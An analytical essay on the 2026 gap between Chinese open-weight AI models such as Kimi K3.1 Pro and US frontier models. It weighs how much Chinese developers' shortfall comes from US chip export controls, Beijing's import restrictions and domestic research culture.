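Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Shen (2026) reports in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Raschka later measured its lag at 95 days. He counts from the first day the public could use a proprietary model with at least the same score to the day the developer published its own model's weights. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale.

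Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested the model that month on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models reached the most severe outcome, being able to run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

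In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would not have got these results from them. The evaluators called their findings preliminary and did not estimate a lag in months. Both institutes tested only hacking, so their results are compatible with a general lag of about three months.

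After Kimi K3, Chinese companies released no flagship model for about two months, while American companies released several. The commentator 佘 (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that some people in China had begun to ask whether Chinese models were finished. On 23 October, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available to customers. The company's own benchmarks showed it roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, two points above GPT-6 Astra and three below Claude Opus 5.5, which mostly supports Moonshot's claim.

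The near-tie was brief, and by 4 December the model trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). That is about the same as the 12-point gap between open and closed models before K3.1 Pro came out. Changes to the index may explain some of the difference, since Artificial Analysis uses different tests in different versions.

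On the steadier Progress Index, Raschka found that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The lag was 52 days if counted to 23 October, when customers could first use K3.1 Pro. By 3 December, Fable 5.1's score was 93 days old and Moonshot had released nothing better. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points to K3.1 Pro's 337. A company's lag grows daily until its next release, so Moonshot could truthfully have quoted either seven weeks or three months.

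Raschka's figures are the best recent measurements of the general gap, but they cover only open-weight Chinese models, so they would miss a stronger closed one. They also leave out unreleased models. American labs may have reached Kimi's level privately well before September, and Moonshot may have had K3.1 Pro for some time before October.

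## What do Chinese companies say holds them back, and how much do they blame US chip controls?

Chinese AI developers who say they are behind usually mention a shortage of advanced chips, and several blame the United States for it. Some also blame habits and markets within China that US controls did not create. The effects of the controls are hard to separate from those of domestic causes, because the US government has changed the controls so often and because in 2026 the Chinese government kept out chips that the US was willing to sell.

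### From the first controls to the overseas data centre rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first chip export controls on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. The controls required companies to get a licence to sell China advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them. Thea Rozman Kendler, a bureau official, noted in the announcement that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030". The bureau was using the target in the State Council's 2017 plan as an argument for withholding the chips China needed to meet it.

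A year later, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the bureau added a limit on performance density (processing power relative to a chip's size) to stop companies from designing chips that avoided the rules. It also required licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centres owned by others, and the bureau asked for comments on that risk. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists "third-party computing" among the parts of the supply chain that remained open to China.

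US policy changed several times under President Trump. In April 2025 the administration halted exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits, and three months later it let them resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a 25% payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) questions whether the law allows such a fee. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau began reviewing H200 licence applications case by case on 15 January 2026, instead of presuming it would refuse them. It capped shipments to China at half the number of the same chip shipped to US customers.

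Few H200s reached China at first. On 24 February a US Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July another official still described the exports as a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August China let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

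AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that by November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to the article. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping such chips to China, but gave no reason.

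Two days earlier, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau had restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November suppliers have needed a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Data centres already above that limit have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

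Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its rating is about 15,800. The limit is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H200s in one data centre or a group of linked ones. That is less than a tenth of what several Chinese companies had each obtained in China.

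### The case that chips are the main constraint

When 36Kr asked Liang Wenfeng in July 2024 whether DeepSeek planned to raise money, he said that it had no plans to do so soon, that money had never been its problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". So he was not using the shortage to attract investors. DeepSeek still released R1 six months later, but nobody knows what it would have built with more chips.

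At AGI-Next in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba estimated that the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He added that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models, while serving customers took up most of Alibaba's, according to ChinaTalk.

These two disadvantages multiply. Suppose an American lab has ten times Alibaba's compute and uses half of it for research, while Alibaba uses a fifth of its own. The American lab then has 25 times as much compute for research.

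Lin did not explain how he arrived at his range, and its upper end is ten times its lower end. Even the lower end, a tenfold shortfall, would put Chinese developers about 20 months behind if compute alone decided who is ahead and leading labs quadrupled their training compute every year. The measured lag is only a few months, so either Chinese developers make up much of the difference in other ways, or national totals are a poor measure of how much compute a company can gather for its best model.

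Lin also said that in 2023 his team lacked the resources to run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it tested ideas on one with 1.8 billion. This shows scarcity inside Alibaba, but US chip controls may not be the cause, since a research team can also be short of chips because its employer gives them to other departments.

Moonshot offered more direct evidence in July 2026, the month it released Kimi K3, when it stopped taking new subscribers, citing a lack of compute. The shortage was probably real, since the company was turning away paying customers. But the pause is stronger evidence of a shortage of compute for running models than for training them, and a sudden rush of customers can cause such a shortage even without export controls.

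On Tencent's earnings call on 18 November, the day before the overseas data centre rule took effect, an analyst's first question was about the rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it had set everyone in China back, that training would suffer and that Tencent's next model might take longer, according to the Chinese technology blogger 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*. The blogger counted a major release of Tencent's Hunyuan model about every two months since April and wrote that the market had expected the next one around the turn of the year. A much longer wait would support Lau's prediction, though models are late for many reasons.

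Tencent's accounts also support Liang's distinction between money and chips, because the company was able and willing to pay for compute but the United States had blocked part of what it wanted to buy. Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026) reports that Tencent's capital spending rose 527% year on year to RMB 81.4 billion in the third quarter. Over the same quarter, the company went from RMB 58.2 billion in net cash to RMB 13.7 billion in net debt, largely because it paid for compute in advance. It is now leaving some of those contracts because of the new rule.

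But on the same call, Tencent said it was giving more of its compute to outside customers, and that its revenue from renting out AI chips had grown by more than 30% in a quarter. A company desperate for compute would presumably keep it for its own use, so Tencent probably lacks only particular kinds of chips. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said that a surprisingly small number of domestic chips could now run its models very efficiently and that he had seen no harm to the cloud business. But training still depends on the advanced chips the rule covers.

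### Imitation, caution and missing customers

Liang thought China needed more than extra chips. In the 2024 interview he said that Chinese companies had spent 30 years waiting for others to invent things and then making money from the applications. The US chip controls cannot have caused this habit, because they began only in 2022. Liang thought the companies lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people, and that without original work China would always be a follower.

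The argument made DeepSeek look good, since 36Kr was interviewing it as an exception to the rule, but the company had results to support it. Its engineers had redesigned attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate words to one another, and 36Kr reported that the new version needed only 5 to 13% of the usual memory. A company that needs less memory per user can serve more users with the same chips, so original research can partly make up for a chip shortage.

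Moonshot later reported a similar gain. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, said at AGI-Next that a different training method had doubled how much Kimi K2 learned from its data, according to ChinaTalk's summary. Liang had estimated in 2024 that China was behind by a factor of two in data efficiency, though American labs have also advanced since then.

Yao Shunyu, who worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent, also saw attitudes as a bigger obstacle than hardware. He told AGI-Next that once somebody has proved that a method works, Chinese teams can reproduce it within months and do it better with very few chips. He said China might still lack enough people willing to take very risky bets. For example, he said researchers preferred to work on pretraining, the well-understood first stage of building a language model, because nobody knows whether research on long-term memory or continual learning will succeed.

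Yao blamed the economy, the business environment and culture. Lin agreed that Americans took more risks, and recalled that wealthy Americans kept investing in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents. But scarce chips may also make researchers cautious. A lab with spare compute can run ten experiments that fail, while a lab that needs nearly all its compute for customers will choose the experiment most likely to work. Lin's description of Alibaba fits this explanation. He also saw an advantage in scarcity, since poorer labs have to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware.

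Among practical obstacles, Yao first listed lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips, and the software developers need to use those chips. He considered China strong in electricity and infrastructure. The complaint about lithography is partly about US controls, which also restrict chipmaking equipment, but weak software is mostly a Chinese problem. In 2024, Liang said many Chinese chip projects struggled because they had no technical community around them and got their information second-hand. Lin hoped China could eventually design models and chips together.

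The other obstacle Yao named was a lack of business customers. He said American companies are more willing to pay for software, so many Chinese teams look for buyers abroad. This may be changing. By November, Tencent's office assistant WorkBuddy was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and Lau said some users spent up to RMB 40,000 a month on tokens, 卫夕指北 reported. The $500 million is Tencent's own figure, extrapolated from a single week, and it includes revenue from other developers' models, so it does not show how much Tencent earns from its own models. Lau thought AI services had got around the piracy that used to hold back software sales.

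### Ren Zhengfei's case for not worrying

The best-known argument against blaming the controls comes from Ren Zhengfei, founder of Huawei, which makes China's most prominent AI chips. The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, printed an interview with him on its front page in June 2025. Caixin Global's *Huawei Founder Says U.S. Chip Ban Won’t Hold China Back* (2025) reported that he played down the effect of the restrictions and pointed to China's power supply, its telecommunications networks and the rapid spread of AI in its factories.

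*Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (Schneider, 2025) is an annotated translation of an interview with Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder. Ren conceded that Huawei's individual chips were one generation behind American ones and said the United States had exaggerated the company's achievements. Later in the interview, he said there was no need to worry about chips, because Huawei could match the best results by stacking chips and linking them in clusters. He said the real bottlenecks were education and the supply of talent. Schneider pointed out that Ren's reassurance about chips contradicted his earlier admission.

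The two claims can both be true. A customer who links enough weaker chips can match the total processing power of fewer, stronger ones, but will need more electricity, more equipment and fast connections between the chips. China's ample power supply makes this more practical there than elsewhere. But linking chips does not help a customer who cannot get enough of any kind.

Ren also had customers to reassure. A month earlier, the US government had warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would violate its export controls. Schneider cites a report that one Chinese data centre company promptly halted a small order. But he thinks Huawei has an incentive to appear weaker than it is, since Washington might then relax its limits on chipmaking supplies. Ren's interview served both purposes, so neither its modest claims nor its confident ones are convincing on their own.

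Events since then have supported what Ren said about running models, which Tencent now does on Chinese chips, but not what he said about training. If Chinese clusters were as good as the best foreign ones and there were enough of them, a rule about overseas data centres would not delay Tencent's next model.

Lau's optimism is more cautious. He expects the domestic supply chain to mature and catch up, and every Chinese company to depend on it eventually, according to Eastmoney, but he gave no date. As a buyer of chips, he has less reason than Ren to praise the Chinese ones.

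### What the speakers had to gain

The day after AGI-Next, Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported one unnamed analyst's suggestion that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy H200s. The timing is consistent with this, since Trump had agreed to the sales a month before and Beijing was reportedly about to approve the imports. Lin's comparison of American and Chinese compute would have been a useful argument for approving them.

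The speakers' requests fit less well with the idea that they were lobbying. Yao wanted progress in Chinese lithography and software, which would make Nvidia's chips less necessary, and he considered a shortage of risk-takers more important than either. Semafor also listed Tencent among the companies that doubted China could catch up, although Yao, who spoke for Tencent, had said there was a high chance of a Chinese company taking the lead. Even if the speakers were lobbying, their figures could still be correct. Any lobbying had little success, since the first H200s arrived seven months later and Beijing was still holding back most of them in November.

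Some of the speakers also had something to lose. Tang Jie, whose company Zhipu had only just gone public, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening, which its new shareholders probably did not want to hear. On the day Tencent announced its results, Lau told investors that a product might be late. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reported that Tencent's adjusted profit had fallen 6%, after a year in which profit grew by more than 10% every quarter. The new rule gave Lau an excuse in advance for a late model, but not for the fall in profit, because the quarter had ended six weeks before the rule came out.

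None of these speakers is on record blaming Beijing. The overseas data centre rule explains why Tencent lost access to rented chips abroad, but the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong were waiting for the Chinese government's approval. A Chinese executive can criticise Washington without risk at home, but complaining about import limits would challenge Xi's policy of self-reliance. So the companies' public statements probably understate how much of the 2026 chip shortage was Beijing's own choice.
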